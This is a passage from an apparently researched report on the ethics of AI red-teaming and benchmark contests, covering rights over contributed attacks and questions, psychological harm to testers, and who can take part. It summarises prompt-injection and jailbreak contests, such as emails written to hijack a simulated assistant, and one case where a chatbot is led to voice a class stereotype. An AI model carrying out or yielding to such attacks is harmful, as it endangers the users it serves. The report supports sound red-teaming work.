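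A complete transfer can also harm a researcher more than a student. Some contributors wrote questions about problems from their own recent research. One topology question relied on an improvement to a known proof, and as far as the question's author knew, nobody had published that improvement. Copyright wouldn't stop the author from publishing the improved proof in new words, but the NDA might, at least until the organizers released the questions. They planned to do that in late 2026. The organizers could have avoided this problem with a clause that let authors publish the mathematics at any time, provided they didn't reveal the question.

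The organizers also found a use for questions they had rejected. They kept a pool of submissions that contradicted themselves, lacked a necessary assumption or had more than one answer. Of the 439 questions in the main benchmark, 99 come from this pool and test whether models notice that something is wrong. No model averaged even 50% on these "refusal" questions.

Son and colleagues don't say whether the people who wrote these 99 questions were paid for them. The rules suggest they weren't, since the organizers paid only for questions that passed their review, and the call listed no price for flawed ones. They could have made an exception once they decided to use the questions, but they don't mention one.

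It is also unclear what rights the organizers had to rejected questions. Contributors transferred all their rights only on acceptance, so the organizers may have had to rely on whatever rights the contributor granted at upload. The organizers also write that they immediately deleted any submission that was "withdrawn or declined", which is hard to reconcile with keeping a pool of rejected ones. Perhaps the deletion rule applied only when the contributor was the one who declined.

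The organizers should have paid for the flawed questions they chose to use. Even at the lowest price, $36, all 99 would have cost only $3,564, or 1.4% of the $260,000 the organizers had set aside for contributors. They could reply that they had asked for sound questions, and that paying for mistakes would encourage people to make them on purpose. That is a good reason not to advertise a price for flawed questions, but it doesn't justify using them without paying. The organizers should also have asked permission, since a mathematician may not want an embarrassing error preserved in a benchmark.

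Another 112 of Soohak's questions came from ScienceBench, a similar project, through what Son and colleagues call a bulk purchase. Nineteen mathematicians had written them. Hosts can evidently sell questions to one another, so contributors should know in advance whether a host may sell their questions and whether they would get a share of the price.

### What citizen scientists expect

iNaturalist is a nonprofit website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals and help each other identify them. In June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's charitable arm to develop generative-AI tools that would help people tell species apart. Many users were furious. Some deleted their accounts or threatened to, and others worried that the tools would give wrong answers, use too much energy or turn years of volunteers' advice into material for Google. iNaturalist replied that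 the grant gave Google no special access to its data.

For years iNaturalist had used its users' photographs to train software that suggests a species, and many users liked it. But they were upset about a new kind of AI and a new sponsor. Gray Swan's contestants could feel much the same way if they were glad to help labs fix their models and then learned that their attacks had helped build a product.

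iNaturalist lets its users choose a license for their photographs and observations, with CC BY-NC as the default. The choice is valuable, and a contest could offer it too. But licenses didn't address most of what upset people. A noncommercial license doesn't stop a nonprofit from building a tool that its users dislike, and it gives them no vote on which grants to accept. Deleting an account is also a poor form of protest. Scientists who have already downloaded the records can generally keep using them, while other users lose the help of an experienced naturalist.

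The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, deal with control more directly. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous scholars wrote the principles partly in response to the open-data movement, which had focused on making data easy to find and reuse and paid less attention to who benefits. Under the principles, Indigenous peoples should have a say over data about their communities, lands and knowledge, even when an individual member has agreed to share it.

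The principles apply directly to some AI testing. If a host wants questions about a community's medicinal plants, or attacks written in an Indigenous language, one contributor's agreement shouldn't decide how the material is used. The host should first ask the community's own institutions, which may want the material kept out of public datasets.

Red teamers in general don't have the same claim, because strangers who enter a contest for fun don't share a history of outsiders taking their knowledge and land. But deciding as a group is still useful to them. A contest with thousands of entrants could let them elect five people to approve or reject any new use of the attacks. That would be quicker than asking everyone, and the committee could read a contract that most contestants wouldn't.

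### Publishing attacks and questions

The strongest reason to publish attacks is that most defenders don't work at large AI labs. A university team or a small company can use the LLMail-Inject data without asking permission. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks typically had 100 to 1,000 attacks based on fixed templates, so developers could build defenses that stopped those attacks but few others. They also note that the dataset from Gray Swan's 2025 challenge remains unreleased.

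Attackers can read published data too. The LLMail-Inject contestants wrote emails to attack a simulated assistant that ran on fairly weak models, but attacks from the contest also worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and, with changes, 37% of the time on a simple coding agent. Publishing the emails probably still helped defenders more than attackers, because criminals can invent social tricks for themselves and defenders need many examples to train on. The balance of benefit and risk would be different for a contest about biological weapons.

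For ordinary attacks, a host could apply the usual disclosure deadline to the whole dataset and then publish the attacks that no longer work on any current model. Researchers would get thousands of attacks, although old ones, and contestants would know when their work would become public.

Benchmark questions have a different problem, usually called leakage, in which a model trained on a question may remember the answer. Training on an attack at least makes the model better at resisting that attack, while training on a benchmark question may teach it almost nothing beyond the answer. A ban on training therefore makes sense for benchmarks, but for red-teaming data it could prevent the fixes that contributors wanted.

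Hosts can prevent leakage by keeping questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes or repeat the test. Son and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and chose a temporary embargo, during which they test models for developers who ask. FrontierMath's original arrangement was worse than either full secrecy or full publication, because OpenAI had most of the answers and its competitors had none. Keeping 50 solutions from OpenAI helps correct that. A host could also give every developer the same small sample and keep the rest to itself.

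### Better terms for reuse

A host could replace one broad permission with several narrow ones. Ruth might let sponsors use her attack to test and repair their models, and decide separately whether anyone may publish it or use it to train a product for sale. The permissions should cover kinds of use rather than particular models. The organizers of LLMail-Inject did some of their most useful work with models released after the contest, and a list of permitted models written in 2024 would have ruled that out.

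Contributors can't see whether a company follows a purpose limit. Nobody can tell from a filter which attacks its developer trained it on. A written limit is still better than the verbal one between OpenAI and Epoch AI, since an employee who sees a breach can cite the limit and a court can enforce it. Companies could also record which datasets went into each product and let an outside auditor check the record.

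The easiest improvement is to notify contributors of new uses, because hosts already have their email addresses. If Gray Swan wanted to train Cygnal on attacks from the 2025 challenge, it could write to the entrants, explain the change and give them 30 days to object. Some messages would go to dead accounts, and the host should keep to the original terms for those entrants rather than treat their silence as agreement.

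An opt-out works only if it comes early enough. A company can leave Ruth's attack out of the next dataset, but it usually can't remove the attack's influence from a finished model without retraining it. Nobody can recall an attack once it is on the internet, either. Opt-outs could also distort research if the best attackers were the most likely to use them. The host could deal with this by deleting the attack's text but keeping a record of the attempt and whether it succeeded, which is all it needs to calculate a success rate.

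It would be fairer to ask contestants to opt in to commercial training on their submissions, since few would expect to be helping to build a product. A host can reasonably require some permissions for entry, such as letting the sponsor use submissions to fix its own model, because the contest would have no purpose without them.

Sharing revenue would probably pay contributors little, though it sounds like the fairest option. Suppose a product trained on contest attacks earned $5 million a year and the host shared 2% of that among 60,000 successful attacks. Each attack would earn $1.67 a year, so someone with ten would get about $17 and someone with 900 about $1,500. The host would also have to decide how much each attack had contributed, which is nearly impossible when a model learns from a million of them, and contributors would have to trust the host's accounts.

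A fee paid in advance would be simpler. The host could offer an extra dollar for each successful attack to anyone who allows commercial training, and pay it along with the prize money. Contributors would give up the chance of a larger share if the product did very well, but they would have the fee even if it failed. The host would also find out whether people think a dollar is enough. If most refused, it would have to raise the fee or train its product on something else.

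## Distressing material and the duty of care

Contributors can't always forget what they wrote or read, even if hosts delete the attacks they collect. *When Testing AI Tests Us* opens with two red teamers who expected to remember a dead face, held up by its hair, "for way too long".

Much AI testing carries no risk of distress. Ruth's white text about medicine orders is unlikely to upset her. But the host might next ask her to test whether a health chatbot will help someone plan a suicide. She would have to imagine a patient in crisis, write that patient's messages, keep trying until the chatbot provided that help, and then read its answer closely enough to rate the harm. If she has lost a patient to suicide, an evening of this work could distress her considerably.

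### Playing the abuser

Red teamers help make the material they look at, while content moderators, who check posts against a website's rules, mostly look at things other people made. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red teamers' work "interactional labor" and compare parts of it to other jobs. Like red teamers, actors play people they would hate to be, therapists spend their days thinking about harms they can't fully prevent, conflict photographers document such harms, and moderators review them over and over.

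The paper has no new data, so its case depends on how well its comparisons hold. Some actors who played patients for medical trainees began to have the patients' symptoms in daily life. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner who answered questions wrongly. When a later team repeated it in virtual reality, participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text. That result is probably the most relevant to chatbot testing, though it shows stress during an experiment, not lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues also cite slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who killed in war, but their experience seems too different from typing to a chatbot to show how often testers are harmed.

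More direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study that surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red teamed AI systems in the summer of 2023, and interviewed 22. Some described moral injury, the guilt or shame that comes from acting against one's own values. People could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful material. One red teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk, then brought the language back to the team.

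Across the whole survey, people with more hours of exposure slept worse. But the average rating for sleep was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares were rare. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red teaming, and nearly everyone was a full-time employee or contractor, so the survey is weak evidence about someone who enters a weekend contest. It could also have missed people who had already quit in distress. However, Pendse and colleagues note that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early study, who answered questions about their well-being, felt positively about the work.

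### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

Testing may be harder on people when the model's insults are about them. In South Korea, graduates of universities outside the Seoul area face a stereotype that they are less able and a derogatory word for their universities, *jibangdae*. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities to get chatbots to express the stereotype. Most chose ChatGPT. Each session paid $38 and lasted at least two hours, including a 20-minute lesson followed by 45 minutes of testing.

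Participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighborhoods wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked ChatGPT to play such a parent talking to a friend after an interview. ChatGPT added details, including that the tutor looked shabby and would shrink in front of the child. Participants also objected to milder replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it themselves. An outsider might have accepted these replies as sensible encouragement.

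Participants believed they caught things that outsiders would have missed. That is plausible, but Kim and colleagues had no group of outsiders for comparison. They cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. This supports the claim that insiders judge replies differently, but not that they are better at provoking them.

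Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the changes (Cohen's d = 1.08), which researchers consider a large effect. Negative feelings rose by almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, while their individual self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant said an AI's insult "feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from what everyone writes.

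Yet 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to do it again. Several were proud of their successful attacks even though the replies hurt. Failure could be a relief, because participants felt the chatbot had defended them. But the one participant who failed every time felt ashamed of having argued for their own inferiority, and in a contest would also have gone unpaid.

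Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading any hateful text, or of doing a frustrating task. They also took the second measurements right after the testing, before the meditation break and the debriefing, and never took a third. So the study shows that the task upset people, but not for how long, or whether the care afterwards helped, though no participant reported sustained distress.

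### Who gets the worst tasks

Kim and colleagues took more care than many companies do. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They found that most companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said staff had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Colleagues looked after each other informally or kept quiet.

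The people with the least power often did the testing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers who defended the system, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. A woman at an e-commerce company said that managers there had gradually moved the testing of AI pornography from men to women because men had objected or left and managers considered women less likely to quit. The claim rests mainly on her account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it does not establish a pattern across the industry.

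One company in the study, which was building a therapy chatbot, did much better. When users who were helping to test the chatbot showed signs of distress, the company offered to meet them and arranged for a counselor to follow up. The interviewee called this a duty because those users were helping the company, and the support did not depend on their being employees.

### Claims for psychological injury

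The lawsuits closest to AI testing have so far produced delays, private settlements and one notable interim order.

The order came from Kenya, where former Facebook moderators sued Meta and its contractor Sama. Daniel Motaung filed the first case in 2022, alleging inadequate mental health support among other things, and a group of 183 moderators filed another in 2023. Nothias (2026) writes that a judge considered Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court ordered Facebook to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care while the second case continued. Mediation then failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

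Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go ahead in September 2024. The employment court was due to rule in both on February 12, 2026, but postponed its rulings that day, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Neither case had reached trial by late March. An AI developer should probably watch what the court does with the "true employer" argument if its contractors' workers test models through the developer's own software.

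In California, independent contractors for Scale AI brought a class action, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, alleging depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury. The National Law Review describes the case as pending in federal court. Scale has also agreed to pay $12.5 million over claims about wages and employment status. The law firm King & Siegel, in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, distinguishes that case from a suit by workers who said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. Scale disputed the claims. Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of the company, which leaves the injury claims to the courts.

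TikTok settled with a contracted moderator, Reece Young, in August 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) doesn't give the terms. Courthouse News reported that the judge had earlier sent the claims of Young's co-plaintiff to arbitration because of an agreement with the outsourcing firm that hired her. Settlements and arbitration may help the people involved, but they don't establish what care other hosts owe. All these plaintiffs were also paid for their work, whereas a contestant or volunteer would first have to persuade a court that the host owed them anything like an employer's duty.

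### Care before and during a test

A useful warning says what the material is, whether it is text or images, and what part the tester will have to play, but many warnings omit these details. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design AI safety tasks for crowdworkers. Some named the content and the feelings it might provoke, while others wrote only that it might be "sensitive". One assumed that regular internet users had already seen such material. Another received a message from a worker who said that a task had given him PTSD.

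Task designers worry that frank warnings will scare people off. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, heard this in sessions with 15 designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform staff. But a designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* noticed more short, vague answers when the warning was inadequate, so losing a few unwilling workers may be worth it even to a host that cares only about data quality. Warnings also have limits. One crowdworker only discovered that they couldn't stand to see people injured when a task showed them a violent fight. Research on social media also suggests that some warnings increase anxiety, especially in people with a history of trauma.

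People therefore need a way to avoid a topic and a way to stop. Filters let workers hide whole categories of task, though some workers in the *Worker Discretion Advised* sessions feared that they would lose income. A platform executive suggested offering a choice between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. Workers in the sessions also wanted higher rates for disturbing tasks, typically $30 to $50 an hour, but some designers feared that a premium would tempt people to ignore their own limits. One designer proposed paying the premium without advertising it. Workers would then have to decide without knowing the terms, so the executive's suggestion seems better, as long as the platform has enough harmless work.

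Contributors have little freedom to stop if stopping costs them a day's earnings. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that quitting wouldn't count against them, but they would lose their pay. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped, which a host can afford for a 45-minute session. For longer tasks, the host could pay for the part completed, as several crowdworkers suggested.

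Hosts can also show images in gray, blur them or mute the sound, which makes moderation easier to bear, though heavy blurring can hide what the moderator has to judge. These measures don't help much with text. One red teamer in *AURA* found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts, because "I didn't come up with this". Prepared prompts work well for routine testing, but they defeat the purpose of a contest for original attacks.

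### Stepping out of role, and counseling

After a performance, some actors "de-role", or deliberately separate themselves from the character, for example by thinking of the character as another person. They may also debrief by talking with others about how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that remote testers could use a separate username or chat program for red teaming, so that closing it marks the end of the role. They also want testers to hear which safety features resulted from their work. These ideas are easy to try and unlikely to hurt anyone, but nobody seems to have tested them on red teamers.

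Kim and colleagues propose counting a chatbot's good replies as achievements too. That way, a tester whose attack fails has still found something, and the developer gets examples of answers that members of the group consider respectful.

Counseling has a longer record, but the evidence is mixed. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. Moderators in other studies feared that counselors would report to their employer, or that describing the material would traumatize the counselor. In one survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but using the services made no significant difference. This doesn't show that counseling fails, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help. Together, these findings suggest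 that a host should pay an independent provider, promise not to ask who used the service, and give testers a way to talk to each other.

Non-disclosure agreements can make it harder for testers to get support. Under an agreement as broad as the one for OpenAI's biology bounty, a tester probably couldn't tell a therapist what the model had written. Adding a sentence that allows confidential conversations with a clinician would fix this. Another could confirm that testers may talk to anyone about how the work affects them, as long as they leave out the technical details.

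The evidence for all these measures is thin. None of the studies of red teamers described here followed participants for months, and none compared testers who got a particular safeguard with similar testers who didn't. A host could test whether debriefing helps by offering a ten-minute session to a random half of its testers, then asking all of them about sleep and intrusive thoughts a week and three months later. Every tester should still get the warning, the right to stop and access to counseling.

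### What reaches volunteers, contestants and crowdworkers

At a one-day event, organizers can explain the risks in person, offer a choice of topics, enforce breaks and notice when a volunteer looks unwell. An event with disturbing material could also have someone like DEF CON's ombuds to help people in distress. But a reaction may start days later, when the volunteer is at home without that support. Organizers should at least give volunteers the details of a free counseling service and write to everyone a week after the event.

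An anonymous contestant is much harder to look after because the host sees only an account. A time limit on the website won't stop contestants from thinking up attacks after they log off. Kim and colleagues screened applicants and turned away seven who showed signs of possible trauma, but doing the same here would mean collecting health information from strangers. A questionnaire that only the contestant sees would be less intrusive, though people could ignore the result.

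Contestants can skip a topic, but doing so may disqualify them from any prize that requires a break on every target behavior, as Gray Swan's first-break bounties did. If one of those behaviors involved child abuse, a contestant who refused to attempt it couldn't win that prize. A host could let each contestant skip one or two behaviors and still qualify.

The host could offer counseling to anonymous contestants by buying sessions in advance and giving codes to those who ask. The provider could accept the codes without passing on any names. If 2% of the roughly 2,000 people in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge had used three sessions each at $150, the sessions would have cost $18,000, about a tenth of the prize money.

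A contracted crowdworker is the easiest of the three to reach, since the platform knows the worker's account, tasks and often hours. The platform can limit disturbing tasks, rotate people onto other topics and pay for counseling that lasts beyond the contract. The ILO treaty's safety rules would also apply in countries that ratify it. But the developer, the platform and a staffing firm may each expect one of the others to provide care, so the developer should write that care into the contract and pay for it. Workers who reach the limit on disturbing tasks should be offered other work at the same rate. Otherwise those who need the money will have a reason to get around the limit.

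## Who takes part, and how the terms decide it

Ruth could enter her contest because she had three free evenings, good English, a bank account in a country where the host could send a prize, and no plans to publish. A nurse on night shifts might not have had the evenings. A pharmacist in Tehran might not have been allowed to sign up, and a university researcher might have decided not to enter after reading the NDA. Hosts seldom learn about these people because they never register.

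The evidence on participation comes mostly from people who took part. It can show how long they stayed and who won, but the reasons others stayed away are usually guesswork.

### Who came to DEF CON in 2023

About 2,500 people lined up for the public red-teaming event in Las Vegas before the doors opened on the first day. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organizers' summary, reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 attacks for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702, an average of about 1.2 per participant.

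Most participants needed a conference ticket and a trip to Las Vegas. SeedAI, one of the organizers, flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of all participants. Most of those students probably wouldn't have come otherwise, so travel money seems to have changed who attended, but nobody knows how many would have paid their own way.

A session lasted only 50 minutes, which suited people who were just curious. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes an 11-year-old who got detailed directions to a nonexistent volcano. A security researcher with 20 years' experience of hacking contests often got stuck, because the task was more like manipulating a person than breaking into a computer. A reporter happened to interview these people, and the organizers' summary doesn't give participants' jobs, incomes or languages. Still, people who would have struggled in an ordinary hacking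 contest could clearly take part in this one.

Participants chose among 21 tasks. Getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while finding a harmful difference between English and another language drew 414, or 2.4% of the total. The organizers had rated the language task as expert-level. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500, so anyone hoping to win in 50 minutes had a reason to choose quicker tasks.

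### The NIST exercise of 2024

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, removed the cost of travel by starting online. In September and October 2024, it worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence on an exercise open to anyone aged 18 or over living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) say in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the organizers made the entry criteria as permissive as possible and invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers. The organizers enrolled 457 people.

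Participants tried to make a meal planner ignore someone's diet, a travel guide invent facts and a television guide give away plots. NIST used these mild failures as stand-ins for more serious ones, so a spoiler represented private or dangerous information. This let people practice red teaming without reading anything upsetting, which probably made the exercise easier to open to strangers.

Many of those who enrolled may have done little. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) count 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions in the pilot's data in *Branching Out*. It is unclear whether the other 406 people tested nothing or NIST analyzed only part of their work. Some drop-off is normal when signing up is free. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box had 504 registrants for a ten-day AI red-teaming contest, and 217 of them took an active part (b3rt0ll0 and z4nn, 2025, *Inside the AI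 Red Teaming CTF*).

The first stage was open, but the next favored people with skill and time to travel. The organizers drew an in-person team from the 30 highest scorers and held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, an invitee with a humanities PhD credits "rhetorical expertise" for some of their success and says they were glad to meet people from Microsoft, Meta and the White House. But the conference ran from Thursday to Saturday, so a high scorer with a strict employer or small children might have had to decline.

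The pilot's public results show little about what the broad recruitment achieved. Five organizations submitted seven applications for testing, according to the pilot's official report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The tables NIST (2025) published with the report record a broken safety rule in 49 of 267 calibrated judgments, or 18%. That figure combines red teaming with scripted prompts and ordinary use, so the volunteers can't be credited with all 49.

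The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 researchers at the Arlington event found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The government hadn't released the results, reportedly for political reasons. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers and humanities graduates found different problems from the security specialists.

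### A few people do most of the work

Even a host that attracts a broad crowd may get most of its results from a small share of them. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers do small research tasks, such as classifying images of galaxies. In their first 180 days, the projects together received 129,540 hours of work from 100,386 people. The most active tenth of each project's contributors did between 71% and 88% of the work, averaging 79%.

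On average, only 27% of volunteers returned to a project for a second day, but they did 85% of the work.

Sauermann and Franzoni estimated the value of this unpaid work in two ways. At $12 an hour, the usual wage for an undergraduate research assistant, it came to $1,554,474. Buying the same number of classifications on Mechanical Turk would have cost $1,543,827. Both come to about $15 per volunteer. These figures estimate the cost of replacing the volunteers, not the value of the discoveries, and Mechanical Turk pays so badly that the second is hardly a fair wage.

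The busiest volunteers also took 14% less time per classification on average. They were generally no faster than the others on their first day, so they seem to have gained speed through practice. The researchers had no background information about the volunteers, so they couldn't tell whether those who kept returning had more free time or liked galaxies more.

Paying contributors doesn't necessarily spread the work more evenly. Anthropic paid its early crowdworkers, and a small minority of them still produced most of the attacks. A time limit might help. At DEF CON in 2023, where participants had limited time, the winner had 21 accepted attacks, or 0.8% of the total. In Gray Swan's month-long 2025 challenge, which had a similar number of participants, each of the top five had about 1.5% of the breaks. The two events differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

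Ranked prizes favor people who can keep going for a month and already know how to attack a model. Hosts can set aside money for beginners, as Gray Swan did with its $100 newcomer awards, but a payment for a first successful attack doesn't give anyone a reason to attempt a second. A host that wants a varied group of testers should check who is still taking part after two weeks. If far more programmers than nurses have stayed, for example, the sign-up figures will overstate how open the contest was.

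### Countries, contracts and languages

Some terms prevent people from taking part at all. In June 2025, Gray Swan barred anyone in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba from its Arena. Nearly 300 million people live in those countries. The ban depended on where people took part from, so an Iranian in Toronto could enter but one in Tehran could not.

US sanctions restrict American companies' dealings with these countries, so Gray Swan may have had little choice about excluding most of them. But hosts need to keep their lists current. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Syria at the end of that month, and a contest that still used the old list would have excluded Syrians for no good reason.

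Winners elsewhere had to pay their own taxes and make sure they could legally accept the prize. That is a nuisance for someone who wins $2,000, but someone who wins $100 in a country with complicated rules on foreign income may not find the money worth claiming. A host could at least list the countries where it has paid winners and the transfer fees they faced.

The terms also required entrants to give Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable license to use and share a submission for any purpose. Entrants had to confirm that they knew of no conflicting contract, including one with a current or former employer. This requirement mainly deters people who read the terms. Many technology companies claim rights over what their engineers invent, so a cautious engineer might need her manager's permission to enter.

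NDAs probably deter academics most. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identified 107 red-teaming datasets and repositories, of which 39 came from universities alone and 34 from universities working with companies. People who publish for a living have little reason to join a program that forbids them to publish anything. An offer of co-authorship, like the one from Humanity's Last Exam, attracts the same people. But no host has reported how many academics turn down an NDA, so the size of the loss is unknown.

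Academic red teaming also draws on a narrow group. The same researchers interviewed 22 people who worked on red teaming. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. This partly reflects who the researchers could reach, since only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to talk. Even so, a program that replaced its NDA with a promise of publication might mostly attract more computer scientists.

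Language rules can restrict what people find as well as who can join. Andreas Haupt, a PhD candidate at MIT who finished in the top ten at DEF CON in 2023, gave models the same prompts in English and in German, his native language. He told CyberScoop that the models were more likely to state false information confidently in German. The 2024 DEF CON event accepted only English from its second day, which would have ruled out that comparison.

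Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, built an exercise around such differences. In late 2024, it worked with Humane Intelligence to test models for cultural bias in nine countries and nine languages, partly in person and partly online. Kennedy and colleagues, one of whom works for the agency, say the results helped with building new tests. They don't say how many failures an English-only exercise would have missed, so the value of the extra languages is still hard to quantify.

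Each new language also needs judges who can recognize an insult or a subtle falsehood in it. A small host can't recruit them for every language. Before the contest starts, it could announce which languages its panel can judge, so that nobody spends an evening on an attack in Korean that the panel can't read.

### Whether small payments put volunteers off

Paying contributors may allow people who can't afford to work for free to take part. But some economists and psychologists think a small payment can also make willing people do less, an effect called crowding out. Someone who was happy to help as a favor may start to see the task as a badly paid job.

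Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each for coming, then asked them to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Three quarters of the students could earn an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, depending on their group. Students with no extra pay averaged 28 correct answers, but those earning 0.1 shekels, about three cents, averaged only 23. The two better-paid groups averaged 35 and 34.

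In another experiment, 180 high school students went door to door in pairs to collect money for charity. Pairs who received only an appeal to goodwill collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for those offered 1% of what they raised and 219 for those offered 10%. The researchers paid the commissions, so the money didn't come out of the donations.

Gneezy and Rustichini assigned people to the groups at random, so pay is a much more likely cause of the differences than it would be in a comparison of two red-teaming programs. But both experiments were short, and all the participants were students. A bounty affects who takes part as well as how hard they try, and because these students had already agreed to take part, the experiments provide little evidence about who a bounty would attract.

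Studies of citizen science don't settle the question. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (2013), Andrew Mao and colleagues took a task from Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project, and gave it to Mechanical Turk workers under several payment schemes. The paid workers could perform about as well as the volunteers, and the payment scheme affected the balance between speed and accuracy. This counts against the idea that paid work is careless. But the workers and the volunteers were different people, so the study doesn't show how the volunteers would have responded if they had started receiving a few cents per image.

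Volunteers seem to have motives that a payment could disturb. *Scientists@Home* cites a study of SETI@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to a search for signals from alien civilizations. These volunteers cared most about helping research, gaining a reputation and learning about technology. However, lending a computer takes much less effort than attacking a chatbot. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* also notes that even the non-cash incentives for science volunteers are not well understood.

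If payment can crowd out people's other motives for helping, a $50 bounty should affect different people differently. Suppose Ruth works nine hours on a report with a 60% chance of acceptance. Her expected pay is $30, or $3.33 an hour. If she joined because she worries about patients, that rate might put her off more than an honest request for free help. A student who finds a flaw in 15 minutes and has the report accepted earns $200 an hour and has no reason to feel insulted. Someone who came only for the money has no other motive to crowd out, so $50 should make that person try harder.

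A host that mostly attracts volunteers with well-paid jobs, and wants flaws that take hours to find, should therefore expect fewer reports with a $50 bounty than with no payment. Nobody seems to have checked this in AI testing. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 believed that early $50 payments had kept their most successful participant going, which is some evidence against the prediction. But his case may not apply here, because he had come to an event that offered cash and could produce single jailbreaks quickly.

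How the host pays may matter as much as the amount. All the Haifa students had received a flat 60 shekels before they started, and the group with no further pay still worked fairly hard. A flat $50 for taking part may feel more like thanks than $50 per flaw, which puts a price on the work. This suggests that a participation fee is better than a small bounty, but that is a guess, because Gneezy and Rustichini didn't compare a flat payment with none.

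### AI tools and the place of beginners

Rules about AI tools also affect who can compete. Read literally, the Arena's ban on automated tools might stop contestants from asking a chatbot to improve the English in an attack, which would be hard on those who already face a language barrier.

Other security contests show what can happen without a clear rule. In capture-the-flag contests, players solve puzzles to find hidden pieces of text called flags. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents now reliably solve easy and intermediate puzzles in the three main categories examined. The organizers of one university contest for beginners told the researchers that language models weren't much help and that the contest needed no policy on them. The researchers' agent then solved 20 of the puzzles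 in under ten minutes.

Competing well can also be expensive. At a major European contest in October 2025, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models. Free entry is little help to a student competing against a team with that budget.

Beginners have also lost the sense that they have a chance. A member of a national team told Macaulay and colleagues that people used to be able to feel this when they joined a contest, but now every puzzle already has dozens of solutions. At an event for younger players, the organizers supplied a model that could explain ideas but not solve the puzzles. Many teams tried to make it solve them anyway, failed and lost interest.

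AI has helped other newcomers. One player faced a puzzle that allowed only printable characters in the attack code, which would most likely have ended the attempt. An AI assistant identified the type of problem and suggested an approach, so the player could keep going, though the assistant didn't solve the puzzle itself. Macaulay and colleagues interviewed only three people and otherwise relied on published tests, public discussions and their own experience as players. Their study gives good reasons why beginners might leave or stay, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

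Rules against using AI are hard to enforce online. RitzSec, an online contest, allowed limited use of AI but not fully automated solutions. After it closed, the organizers banned about a hundred teams. They had asked the teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions in writing, interviewed the top teams, and looked for made-up flags (the strings teams submit to show they solved a challenge) of a kind that people almost never submit. Another contest, KalmarCTF, had a separate scoreboard for people who didn't use AI, but offered no prizes on it. Macaulay and colleagues doubt that such a division will attract many players unless it offers something worth winning.

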